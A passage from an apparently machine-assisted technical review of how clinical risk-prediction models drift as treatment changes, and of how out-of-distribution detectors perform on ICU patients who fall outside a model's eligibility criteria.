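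The shift was also uneven. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the effect of an urgent operation on risk stayed fairly stable, while poor function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk than the original score assumed. So dividing every prediction by the same number would not have corrected the score. General progress in care is a likely cause of the drift, but no single treatment stands out.

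EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. In the Netherlands, it has ranked patients well but persistently overestimated their risk. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) followed 103,404 operations from 2013 to 2019 in three-month intervals. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, so the model overpredicted deaths in every interval. EuroSCORE II is still among the most widely used scores, and a recalibrated EuroSCORE 3 was recently introduced, according to the July 2026 review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

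In British data from the same years, by contrast, models became worse at ranking patients by risk. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, trained five new models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The fitted trends imply that over those 27 months AUROC for logistic regression fell by about 0.025 from an initial 0.831, while AUROC for a neural network fell by about 0.04.

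Logistic regression showed no significant loss of calibration. Dong and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between predicted risk and actual death rate across bands of patients, and this model's gap was only 0.3 percentage points over the whole test period. A recently trained model can therefore stay calibrated for two years, at least on average. But because only 2.76% of all the patients died, low-risk patients dominate that average, and it could hide larger errors among the few at high risk.

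Dong and colleagues also report a gap of about 36 percentage points for EuroSCORE II, which is hard to believe. They report average predictions of 3% for survivors and 12% for patients who died, so the model's predictions can't have been wrong by 36 points on average. An earlier analysis of the same operations, *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, found no significant difference in calibration between EuroSCORE II and the newer models.

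### Kidney injury and cardiovascular disease

Models predicting which patients in American veterans' hospitals would develop acute kidney injury during their stay drifted much as EuroSCORE did. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study by Davis and colleagues, who trained several types of model on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every type of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk.

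Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% would have had an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.8 by the end. Patients were also getting older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which would be expected to raise the rate of kidney injury. Safer hospital care could explain the fall, but so could less frequent testing of kidney function, because staff would then miss mild injuries. The use of various medications also increased, but the evidence doesn't connect any of them to the error.

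Cardiovascular risk scores estimate a healthy person's risk of disease over several years, and doctors use them to decide who should take preventive drugs such as statins. As more people take the drugs, fewer should fall ill than an old score predicts.

Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of model on the records of 1.1 million people in England in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*. They refitted three established scores (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN) and several machine learning models to patients whose starting date was in 2000 or earlier. They then used them to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years for patients who started between 2000 and 2010.

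AUROC fell further as the gap between training and testing grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. Calibration worsened most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially. Li and colleagues suspected concept shift because most patient characteristics, apart from blood pressure and smoking, hardly changed.

Li and colleagues did not isolate the effect of any treatment, and statins alone do not explain their results well. Statins protect mainly against blocked arteries, so their spread should have disrupted predictions for coronary disease at least as much as those for heart failure. Changes in recording may also have affected the results. Smoking status was missing for 71% of patients and had to be estimated, so a change in how often family doctors recorded it could look like a change in smoking. They also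 excluded everyone whose records ended within five years without the disease, which removed about two thirds of the people otherwise eligible for the heart failure analysis. If that share varied from year to year, the recorded incidence would vary with it.

Retraining the models each year kept AUROC within 2% but barely improved calibration. One reason may be that a five-year outcome takes five years to observe, so even the updated models learned from patients who had started at least five years before the people they were tested on.

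*Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (Cortez-Sandoval, Eras Lévano and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often overestimated risk in present-day patients, in this case people with type 2 diabetes. The review combined 13 studies and obtained an average AUROC of 0.69. The studies reported calibration too inconsistently to combine, and they span many countries, so the review can't show how much of the overestimation comes from newer treatment. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that doctors around the world still routinely used models from the 1990s and 2000s with only minor changes.

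### COVID-19 before and after dexamethasone

COVID-19 ought to provide a clearer test because treatment changed abruptly. In June 2020, a large British trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who were on oxygen or a ventilator, but did not help patients who needed neither. A model trained in the first months of the pandemic should therefore have begun to overestimate the risk of death for patients on oxygen or a ventilator, while staying about right for the others.

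The validation that Van Calster and colleagues describe tested the Wang clinical model, which predicts death in hospital, on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77 and the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, so about two patients died for every three deaths predicted. An effective new drug could produce that result, but so could differences between the cohorts, which varied in location and patients (average age ranged from 45 to 71). The analysis did not separate cohorts from before and after dexamethasone came into use, so it can't show whether the drug caused the overprediction.

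The spread between cohorts also suggests other causes. In a new cohort, the observed-to-expected ratio could plausibly lie between 0.23 and 1.89. Near the top of that range, almost twice as many patients would die as the model predicts, which a drug that saves lives can't explain. Even a before-and-after comparison in one hospital would have to account for changes in testing, new variants, vaccination and crowding on the wards.

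### Why ranking often survives

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that differences in time and place typically harm calibration more than ranking. The original EuroSCORE and the kidney injury models follow this pattern, and the lymphoma index largely does. In the English cardiovascular data, calibration and ranking declined together. In the British surgical data, the ranking of a logistic regression worsened while its average calibration stayed stable.

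An invented example shows how the usual pattern arises. A model sorts patients into three groups of equal size and correctly predicts risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. Its AUROC is 0.66. Better care then halves everyone's risk, to 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The model now predicts twice as many events as occur, but its AUROC falls only slightly, to 0.65, because reducing every patient's risk by the same proportion doesn't change their order.

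Now suppose that the new treatment goes only to the third group and cuts its risk from 20% to 4%. Total events fall by 46%, nearly the same as the 50% before. But the patients whom the model ranks highest are now the safest, and AUROC drops to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A protocol is therefore most likely to disrupt a model's ranking when it directs an effective treatment at the patients with the highest predicted risk. The lymphoma index still ranked the risk groups correctly because rituximab went to patients in every group and helped them in roughly equal proportion.

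A model can also rank patients less accurately when they are more alike, even if treatment hasn't changed. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing the models on more uniform patients.

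### Separating treatment from other causes

EuroSCORE II overestimates deaths in the Netherlands, but it underestimated them at a heart surgery centre in Latin America, 2,600 metres above sea level. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (October 2026) reports a predicted mortality of 3.1% at that centre and an actual mortality of 7.9%. Among patients having repeat heart surgery, *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* (August 2026) found a respectable AUROC of 0.80 but 46% more deaths than predicted. Neither error required a change in treatment protocol. If a hospital began to take on more repeat operations in the same year that it adopted a new drug, an error caused by the change in patients could be wrongly attributed to the drug.

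Timing helps narrow down the cause. A new treatment policy with a known start date should produce a change soon after that date, as in British Columbia, whereas an ageing population produces a slow trend. Sudden changes can also have administrative causes. In the British surgical data, the mix of planned, urgent and emergency operations shifted sharply between November and December 2017 and again between June and July 2018, and the models' overall performance dropped around the same times. Dong and colleagues did not trace these shifts to any treatment. A bed shortage that delayed planned surgery could cause such a shift, as could a change in how staff classify urgency.

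Comparing patients with the same recorded characteristics rules out some of these alternatives. Sehn and colleagues did this by adjusting for age and IPI score, and the estimated benefit hardly changed (0.43, against 0.40 without adjustment). The two groups therefore didn't differ much on the traits in the score, but the adjustment couldn't account for differences in traits outside it.

Patients whom a new policy doesn't cover can also help show whether the treatment change affected outcomes. British Columbia recommended R-CHOP for advanced lymphoma, so patients with limited disease who stayed on the old treatment could serve as a comparison group. They would have used the same hospitals, laboratories and record systems in the same months. If their survival had improved as much as that of patients with advanced disease, rituximab would be a much less convincing explanation for the improvement.

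## Building test groups from clinical status and treatment received

Zadorozhny and colleagues test OOD detectors on patients who fell outside a model's criteria. Every ICU has records of such patients, while few hospitals have records of a protocol change as clean as British Columbia's. Their test needs no outcome data, so a hospital can run it before changing any treatment.

### The procedure

1. Fix the in-distribution cohort, meaning the patients and moments that meet all the criteria. Split it into training, validation and test data (70%, 15% and 15% in Amsterdam), and train the detector on the training part.
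2. Choose a dynamic criterion, such as being off the ventilator.
3. Collect the records that fail this criterion. They form the OOD group.
4. Use the trained detector to score the OOD group and the eligible patients in the test data.
5. Label every eligible patient 0 and every OOD patient 1, and compute the AUROC of the novelty score.

Suppose three eligible patients score 1, 2 and 4, and two ventilated patients score 3 and 5. The ventilated patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

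If the excluded records contain too few suitable patients, researchers can instead withhold a group that meets the inclusion criteria. For example, they might remove everyone who came off a ventilator less than two days before discharge from the cohort, train a new detector on the remaining patients, and treat the withheld patients as OOD. Ulmer and colleagues used this design on American ICU records, separating elective from emergency admissions to imitate a protocol change that alters where patients come from.

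Withholding a group of patients from training requires a new training run for each group, and it tests a detector that nobody will deploy. The hospital's detector will have learned from those patients and should not flag them. If the test groups consist of excluded patients instead, a single detector can score every group, and it can be the one the hospital plans to use.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested each input for a statistically significant difference between the group and the rest of the training data, and reported the share of inputs that differed. This check is useful because no detector can separate two groups whose inputs have the same distribution. But the share also depends on group size. Even a trivial difference is significant in a group of 15,000 records, while a large difference may not be significant in a group of 57, so researchers should report the size of the differences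 too.

### The Amsterdam groups

Zadorozhny and colleagues built four sets of dynamic groups from the Amsterdam records.

| Criterion | OOD group | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Days before discharge | Earlier days of the stay, bracketed by distance from discharge | Smaller for brackets further from discharge |
| Discharge destination | Intensive or critical care unit of another hospital | 245 |
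| | Another hospital | 456 |
| | Died in the ICU, with autopsy | 4 |
| | Died in the ICU, without autopsy | 6 |
| Device | Ventilator | 15,374 |
| | Continuous blood filtration, a slow form of dialysis | 1,610 |
| Drug in the last 24 hours | Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels | 774 |
| | Enoximone, which strengthens the heartbeat | 57 |

The paper describes all of these numbers as patients, but some must be daily rows, because it reports 40,923 eligible "patients" in a dataset of 15,753 patients and 58,142 rows. The ventilator figure is probably also a count of rows, since 15,374 patients would be 98% of the unit's patients. The criteria removed 17,219 rows, and the ventilator and filtration groups together would account for nearly all of them.

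The drug groups are harder to interpret because one passage of the paper compares them with patients on their last ICU day and another with eligible rows from the whole stay. According to de Hond and colleagues, 10,807 of the 15,753 Amsterdam patients received a vasopressor or inotrope (drugs that support blood pressure or the heart) at some point. Unless most of them had a different drug, a search of every ICU day should have found far more than 774 rows with norepinephrine. The group probably consists of people who were still on norepinephrine within a day of leaving the ICU and were much further into recovery than a patient in shock on the first night.

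The destination groups total 711 patients, but the criteria removed only 582 from that dataset. Either the two groups of transferred patients overlap, or some patients who should have been excluded stayed in the in-distribution data, which would make the groups harder to tell apart.

Small groups also make the AUROC less precise. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80, a standard approximation puts the standard error at about 0.01 for a group of 774 patients, 0.035 for 57 and 0.13 for 4. An AUROC based on four deaths could easily be 0.2 too high or too low. Zadorozhny and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and reported the spread, but because the runs used the same four patients, that spread doesn't show how much the AUROC would vary with different patients. The approximation also underestimates the standard error if it is calculated from the number of rows instead of patients,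 because one patient's days resemble each other. If each filtered patient had the treatment for a week, 1,610 daily rows would come from 230 people.

### Inputs that reveal the treatment

A hospital that reliably records ventilation can keep ventilated patients away from a model by checking the record, so it doesn't need a detector for them. The ventilated group is still useful for testing a detector because it can stand in for future patients whom no rule covers yet. In this test, the detector has to identify the ventilated patients by their physiology.

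None of the 56 inputs directly recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator or blood filtration. Such an input would have been 0 in every training row and 1 for every patient in the OOD group, so a detector could have separated the two groups using that input alone. The AUROC would have been close to perfect, but it wouldn't have shown how the detector would respond to any other kind of patient.

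Some inputs nevertheless come close to recording ventilation, including the oxygen fraction in the inhaled air, the volume of each breath and a sedation score. Staff seldom measure breath volume in patients who breathe unaided, so a real measurement may stand out from the value used to fill the gap in the eligible rows. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, mention the oxygen fraction as one of two settings that researchers use to identify ventilation when start and stop times are missing. Creatinine, urea and urine output are less direct signs of blood filtration. All three reflect kidney function, and filtration lowers creatinine and urea.

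Researchers can remove the most revealing inputs, retrain the detector and see how far the AUROC falls. Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend SHAP, a method that divides a novelty score among the inputs, so that doctors can judge whether the inputs that contribute most make clinical sense. If breath volume alone accounts for most of the score, the test has measured little more than whether a patient is on a ventilator.

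The group labels can be wrong too. Albu and colleagues warn that gaps in recording can make one period of ventilation look like several, and that staff often enter billing codes after the procedure. They advise checking how many episodes each patient has, how long they last and how far apart they are. Using a central line, a catheter in a large vein, to identify patients on norepinephrine can miss those who receive the drug another way. *Utility of a Peripheral Intravenous Catheter for Administration of Vasopressors* describes a study in which starting the drug through an ordinary arm cannula spared 51.6% of patients a central line.

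### Days counted back from discharge

The last day of a stay, the number of days before discharge, and the discharge destination are known only in hindsight. Albu and colleagues advise against any inclusion or exclusion criterion that uses data from after the prediction.

In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) tested how choosing the prediction time by working back from the outcome affects a model that predicts death in hospital. When they took both training and test data from 24 hours before death or discharge, the AUROC was 0.963. These are the easiest cases, because patients look well when they are about to go home and very ill when they are about to die. The same model performed much worse when they tested it at a time fixed in advance, 12 hours after admission.

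A detector can benefit from the same kind of contrast. Comparing last days with days long before discharge leaves out the mornings when doctors considered discharge but decided to wait, and they would consult the model on those mornings too. The groups furthest from discharge also contain only long-stay patients, since someone who stayed two days has no row from four days before discharge. A detector might score those rows highly because long-stay patients are unusual even on their last day. Comparing those rows with the same patients' last days would remove that explanation.

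Some hospitals record the time of the discharge decision. In *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge*, McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues (2019) used the "callout", the time when doctors declared a patient clinically ready to leave intensive care. In Bristol, a quarter of patients stayed more than a day after callout. A group defined as "one day before discharge" would include many of these patients, who were already well enough for the ward.

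McWilliams and colleagues took their examples of patients who were not ready from 3 to 8 days before callout, skipping the first 24 hours of the stay. This still relies on hindsight because it counts back from callout, and these examples can come only from patients who stayed at least four days. In their American data, three quarters of patients stayed 3.34 days or less. A researcher can avoid counting backwards by applying the eligibility rule at a fixed time, such as eight o'clock each morning, with only the data available by then.

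### Several rows from one patient

If researchers split daily rows at random, a patient's Wednesday may end up in the training data and her Thursday in the test data. Because the two days are much alike, Thursday gets an unduly low novelty score, which raises the AUROC. The error can also go the other way, so the net effect is hard to predict. If she was on a ventilator on Monday and that day is in the test data, her later days in the training data may make it look more familiar than another patient's day on a ventilator would, which lowers the AUROC.

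Assigning each person to training or test data before selecting any rows prevents the same person from appearing in both. Sherman and colleagues kept each admission on one side of the split so that their model was not tested on admissions it had memorised. Dam and colleagues kept all of a patient's admissions together, which matters in Amsterdam because many patients are readmitted. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* reports 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients in the Amsterdam unit's public database. Zadorozhny and colleagues give the proportions of their split but don't mention grouping rows by patient. Whether they did so matters most for the device tests, which used rows from the whole stay.

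Splitting by patient makes the OOD groups smaller. If only 15% of patients are available for testing, the 1,610 filtration rows shrink to about 240. Researchers can recover the rest by rotating which patients they hold out and training a new detector each time.

Patients with long stays also get too much weight when every row counts equally. Sherman and colleagues found that drawing six random moments from each admission, instead of using every day, raised their mortality model's AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900. For a detector test, drawing one random row per patient and repeating the draw gives each patient equal weight.

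### Treatment and severity

Patients who receive intensive treatment are usually sicker than those who don't. In the Leiden data of de Hond and colleagues, 442 of the 7,119 patients who had received a vasopressor or inotrope (6.2%) died or returned to the ICU within 7 days of discharge, compared with 135 of the other 2,933 (4.6%). A detector that gives high scores to patients on norepinephrine may therefore be responding to severe illness in general. If so, it could miss a protocol that brings in mildly ill patients on an unfamiliar treatment, and it might flag the sickest eligible patients, for whom a discharge model's warning matters most.

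One way to separate the effects of treatment and severity is to keep the treatment the same while severity changes. Zadorozhny and colleagues took patients with at least three days of ventilation and compared the first day, a middle day and the last. All three groups are on a ventilator, so a detector that responded only to ventilation would score them about equally. Scores that fall towards the last day suggest that the detector responds to recovery, but they could also reflect the lower ventilator settings doctors use as patients improve.

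The opposite comparison keeps severity the same and varies the treatment. For each patient on norepinephrine, a researcher looks for a patient not on it who has similar blood pressure, lactate and consciousness, then tests whether the detector can tell the two groups apart. If few patients have a match, the researcher can't use the data to separate treatment from severity.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, split two American ICU databases by static variables, including age, sex, type of admission and first care unit, rather than by dynamic criteria. They judged that static splits better imitate the shifts that occur in practice. Each patient stays in one group throughout, so the researcher needs no hindsight to assign them. But a hospital's rules partly determine which unit a patient enters first, so a change in protocol can alter this variable even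 though it is fixed for each patient. Both kinds of split are still needed, because a group based on first care unit can imitate a change in admission rules, but not a decision to send patients to the ward sooner after stopping a drug.

### From a protocol change to a test group

Intravenous vasopressors are a leading reason for ICU admission, according to *LIBERATE* (Opgenorth, Baig and colleagues, 2022), the plan for a trial of midodrine, a tablet that raises blood pressure. If midodrine lets patients come off the infusion safely, a hospital might keep them in the ICU for less time afterwards. In the trial in *Effect of Oral Vasopressors Used for Liberation from Intravenous Vasopressors*, patients could stop the study drug and go to the ward only after their blood pressure had stayed on target for more than 24 hours without an infusion.

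Suppose a hospital has a similar 24-hour rule and plans to relax it for patients on midodrine who needed only a low dose of vasopressor. It sets the limit at 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the median vasopressor dose at which doctors started midodrine in the studies reviewed in *Midodrine initiation criteria, dose titration, and adverse effects*. Let *h* be the number of hours since the infusion stopped, and *d* the highest vasopressor dose in the past 24 hours.

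- Before: the patient meets all the other discharge criteria, and *h* ≥ 24.
- After: the patient meets all the other discharge criteria, *h* ≥ 4, and *d* ≤ 0.08.

Everyone who meets the old rule also meets the new one, because *d* is 0 after 24 hours without an infusion. The new rule also includes patients who meet the other criteria, stopped the infusion at least 4 but less than 24 hours ago, and had no dose above 0.08. Five invented patients, assessed at 8 a.m., illustrate the selection.

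| Patient | *h* | *d* | Other criteria | Before | After | In the test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | Met | Eligible | Eligible | No |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | Met | Not eligible | Eligible | Yes |
| C | 10 | 0.20 | Met | Not eligible | Not eligible | No |
| D | 10 | 0.05 | Not met (on a ventilator) | Not eligible | Not eligible | No |
| E | Still running | 0.05 | Met | Not eligible | Not eligible | No |

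Splitting patients on "norepinephrine in the last 24 hours", as in the Amsterdam test, would have put B, C, D and E in one OOD group. C and D are likely to look more unusual than B, so a good AUROC for that group could hide a failure to recognise B, the only patient the new protocol would bring in.

The researcher trains the detector on patients who meet the old rule, then uses it to score a test set containing both such patients and patients like B. Each patient contributes the first morning they qualify for their group. Most patients like B meet the old rule a day later, so all their rows must stay out of the training data.

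The software presented in *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) can help with the selection. The user writes the eligibility rule in a configuration file, and the program returns a table with the patient identifier and prediction time for every moment that qualifies. A researcher could write one file for the old rule and one for the new, run both on the same records and keep the moments that qualify only under the new rule. Other hospitals could reuse the files after changing the definitions of local codes. Exact rules are needed because, according to Xu and colleagues, an earlier attempt to rebuild the cohorts of published studies from one public ICU database failed more than half the time.

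Before relying on the result, the researcher should compare the written rule from before the protocol change with what doctors actually did. McWilliams and colleagues turned a published set of discharge criteria into 15 conditions that a computer can check, such as a systolic blood pressure of at least 100. Among patients whom doctors had declared ready for discharge and who then did well, only 1.1% in the American data and 6.6% in the Bristol data met all 15. If a hospital's doctors depart from its written rule this often, a test group built from that rule will miss many of the patients whom the change affects.

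A stricter protocol needs different handling. If the hospital instead lengthened the wait from 24 to 48 hours, the training data would already include the newly ineligible patients, so the detector would correctly classify them as familiar. The software can exclude them with a rule, but not with a novelty score.

Even a well-chosen group only approximates the patients who would be treated under the new protocol. Patients like B in the old records came off the infusion without midodrine, when their doctors judged that they could manage without support. With midodrine available, doctors may stop the infusion earlier in the illness. In one trial covered by the midodrine review, patients on the drug came off the infusion after an average of 79 hours, compared with 166 hours for the control group. Another trial found medians of 16.5 and 19 hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance.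 If the larger effect is typical, patients four hours off the infusion under the new protocol will be at an earlier stage of recovery than the historical group, and their blood pressure will partly reflect the midodrine.

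## How well detectors recognise patients outside the criteria

Detectors differ in how they turn a patient's record into a novelty score, and their results vary widely. In Amsterdam, one method almost perfectly separated some excluded groups from eligible patients, but on American records it rated patients from unfamiliar units as more typical than the patients it was trained on.

### How a detector produces a novelty score

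A hospital that already has a prediction model can use the model's own uncertainty to detect patients outside the criteria. For a classifier, which gives each possible outcome a probability, the simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest probability. A patient with a 5% predicted risk of death has a 95% predicted chance of survival, so the score is 0.05. With two outcomes, the score peaks at 0.5, when the predicted risk is 50%. Other scores measure how much predictions differ across several trained networks, known as an ensemble.

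When the outcome is rare and every predicted risk is below 50%, the simple score equals the predicted risk, so ranking patients by novelty is the same as ranking them by risk.

Other detectors ignore the outcome and learn what the training patients' data look like:

- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The one that Zadorozhny and colleagues used reduced 56 inputs to 20 numbers. The novelty score is the reconstruction error. If urea and creatinine rise together in the training patients, one number can represent both, and the network will poorly reconstruct a patient with high urea and normal creatinine. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each record to a probability distribution instead of a single set of numbers.
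- A normalizing flow learns a chain of reversible transformations, *f*, that turns the training data into a normal distribution. The density of a record is then log *p*(*x*) = log *N*(*f*(*x*)) + log |det *J*(*x*)|, where *N* is the normal density and the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. The novelty score is −log *p*(*x*).
- Distance methods measure how far a patient is from the training patients. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the average patient and allows for the spread of each input and the correlations between inputs. Nearest-neighbour methods use the closest training patients. The local outlier factor compares how densely patients cluster around the new patient with how densely they cluster around that patient's neighbours.

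### Why a classifier can be confident far from its data

Suppose a model predicts death from blood lactate alone, with log-odds of −3 + 0.5 × lactate. A lactate of 2 gives a risk of 12%, 6 gives 50%, and 20 gives 99.9%. If someone types 200 by mistake, a value no patient could have, the predicted risk is practically 100%. The model therefore gives a more confident prediction for the typing error than for a lactate of 6, which ICU doctors see regularly.

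Many neural networks have the same problem. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and apply one linear formula within each, before converting the result to probabilities. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that if one input keeps growing, the patient's record eventually stays within a single region. The formula's output then grows without limit, and the uncertainty settles at a fixed level. Under mild conditions, this also applies to ensembles, whose members disagree near the boundary between outcomes but can agree far from the data.

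*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) showed that a ReLU network's confidence can become arbitrarily high on inputs far from its training data. On such inputs, radial basis function networks instead give all outcomes almost equal probabilities.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested detectors on corrupted records from eICU, a database of patients from many American hospitals. They multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100 or 1,000. As the multiplier grew, the AUROC of a standard network's simple uncertainty score fell from 0.405 to 0.271 and then to 0.142, which means the score increasingly rated corrupted records as more familiar than uncorrupted ones. The AUROC of another detector, the local outlier factor, rose from 0.844 to 0.905 over the same range.

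### Clinical groups that uncertainty missed

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could identify realistic patient groups that they had withheld from training. The groups were defined by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. They trained eight types of classifier to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database) and 38,072 stays in the eICU database. They also trained an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a simpler linear method.

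No method reliably detected any clinical group except newborns in the Boston data. The failures included the split by admission type, which was meant to imitate a protocol change. When emergency patients were the withheld group, the classifiers' uncertainty identified them barely better than guessing.

The classifiers were especially bad at recognising elective patients, even though 64% of the inputs differed significantly between these patients and the rest of the Boston training data. This may be because patients admitted for planned care usually have a lower risk of death, so a classifier can confidently predict that they will survive, and that confidence makes them seem familiar. The autoencoder and PPCA did less badly. On a two-dimensional map of the eICU data, elective patients were scattered among the others, so a group may not stand out even when many individual inputs differ.

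### Treated patients and a new disease

Because of these failures, Zadorozhny and colleagues left out classifier uncertainty and compared six other detectors on the Amsterdam groups. The flow model did best on most tests. It detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure with an AUROC of up to 0.97 to 0.98, and it detected patients four to five days from discharge nearly perfectly. For five of the six detectors, AUROC was higher the further patients were from discharge.

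Patients whom a modest protocol change makes eligible would probably be much closer to discharge, and so harder to detect.

The Amsterdam tests also included a new disease, COVID-19. The flow model detected 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected cases, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both groups. The autoencoder, the VAE and PPCA exceeded 0.70 for COVID-19 patients.

The flow model may have been responding to something other than the disease. Some of the suspected patients presumably did not have COVID-19, yet the model detected that group well too. Both groups' records came from a database set up for the pandemic, so differences in recording, period or severity could also have raised their scores. Testing the model on patients with other illnesses from the same months, with data extracted the same way, would help separate these explanations.

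### Near and far patients

Researchers call patients "near-OOD" if they resemble the training data and "far-OOD" if they are very different. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 detectors on both groups. For the far tests, they trained on one American database and treated patients from another as OOD. For the near tests, they split a single database by a patient characteristic. After selecting patients, they had 54,826 from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

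The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods. The Mahalanobis version measures distance within a prediction network's internal representation of the patient.

| Training patients | OOD patients | VAE | Flow | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.874 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vascular ICU | Other first care units | 0.797 | 0.318 | 0.740 |
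| MIMIC-IV, surgery on day of admission | Other admission types | 0.632 | 0.440 | 0.622 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.570 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.516 |

The detectors distinguished patients from different databases well, but were close to guessing when patients were split by age. The age results are weaker evidence against the detectors than they appear, because the benchmark removes the characteristic used for the split. The detectors therefore had to infer age from vital signs and other measurements, which can be almost identical in a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old.

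The best methods separated patients by first care unit and admission type better than chance, but imperfectly. These splits are more relevant to protocol changes than splits between databases. The patients a new discharge rule brings in are also likely to be near-OOD (out of distribution but similar to the training patients), so the between-database results are a poor guide to how well a detector would find them.

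### Why the flow results conflict

The flow model was the best detector in Amsterdam, yet its AUROC on the first-care-unit split averaged only 0.318 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.039. In about 68% of pairs, the patient from another unit had a lower novelty score than the patient from the heart and vascular ICU. Reversing the scores would raise this AUROC to 0.682, but it would lower the AUROC for detecting eICU patients from 0.874 to 0.126.

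One possible cause is that high density does not always mean that a patient is typical of the training data. Suppose systolic blood pressure averages 120 in both the training patients and a new group, but the standard deviation is 20 in the training patients and only 5 in the new group. Most of the new patients are near the centre, where density is highest, so even a perfect density model would give them lower novelty scores than most training patients, and its AUROC for detecting them would be 0.16. The flow model could have made this error if patients from other units varied less than heart surgery patients in some respects.

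Zadorozhny and colleagues offer a different explanation for one of the flow model's few poor results in Amsterdam, on four patients who died and had an autopsy. Flows are designed for continuous data, but 84 of that dataset's 150 inputs were categorical, such as yes-or-no items. This can't explain the Boston result, because nearly all of the MIMIC-IV inputs were continuous. Most of them, 378, came from calculating six statistics for each of nine measurements over seven time windows.

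Many of those inputs overlap. For example, the average heart rate over the last quarter of the record includes the readings from the last tenth, which has its own average. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggested that flows fail on images because neighbouring pixels are correlated, and that tables are less prone to this. The overlapping time windows may have created similar correlations in the MIMIC-IV table. The flow also had to learn these 378 inputs from only the heart and vascular patients among the 18,180, whereas the main Amsterdam dataset had 56 inputs. Neither study tested these explanations.

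The patient groups differed too, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a hospital shouldn't choose a flow model because of the Amsterdam results alone. It should compare several detectors on its own patients, including groups similar to the patients in the training data.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not solved the near-OOD problem. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained network with an untrained copy. Training changes only the parts of this type of network that the training patients activate, so an unfamiliar patient should produce similar responses in both copies. On the eICU tests, the method scored 0.614 on the ethnicity split and 0.505 on the age split. The older flow model had scored 0.611 on the ethnicity split.

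*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 datasets for detecting outliers in tables, 800 of them synthetic, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) introduced OutFormer, a pretrained model that scores the rows of a new table without being trained on that table. This could appeal to hospitals with few records, but performance on outliers such as fraud or equipment failure is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise newly eligible patients.

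Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, examined a problem closer to changing hospital practice. Using 14 tables from several fields, they tested whether detectors could accept familiar categories of case from new groups or later periods while flagging categories absent from the training data. Of 14 detectors, 13 gave familiar categories higher novelty scores when the rows came from a new group or period. OutFormer's average AUROC was 0.682, below the 0.742 of a simple nearest-neighbour method. Their own method reached 0.818 by holding out groups of training data to learn how new but acceptable cases normally score.

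In a separate comparison on six of the tasks, eight detectors had AUROCs 5 to 16 percentage points higher when tested on familiar groups. A hospital that tests a detector only on patients from the training years may therefore underestimate how many false alarms the detector will raise later.

### Novelty and prediction error

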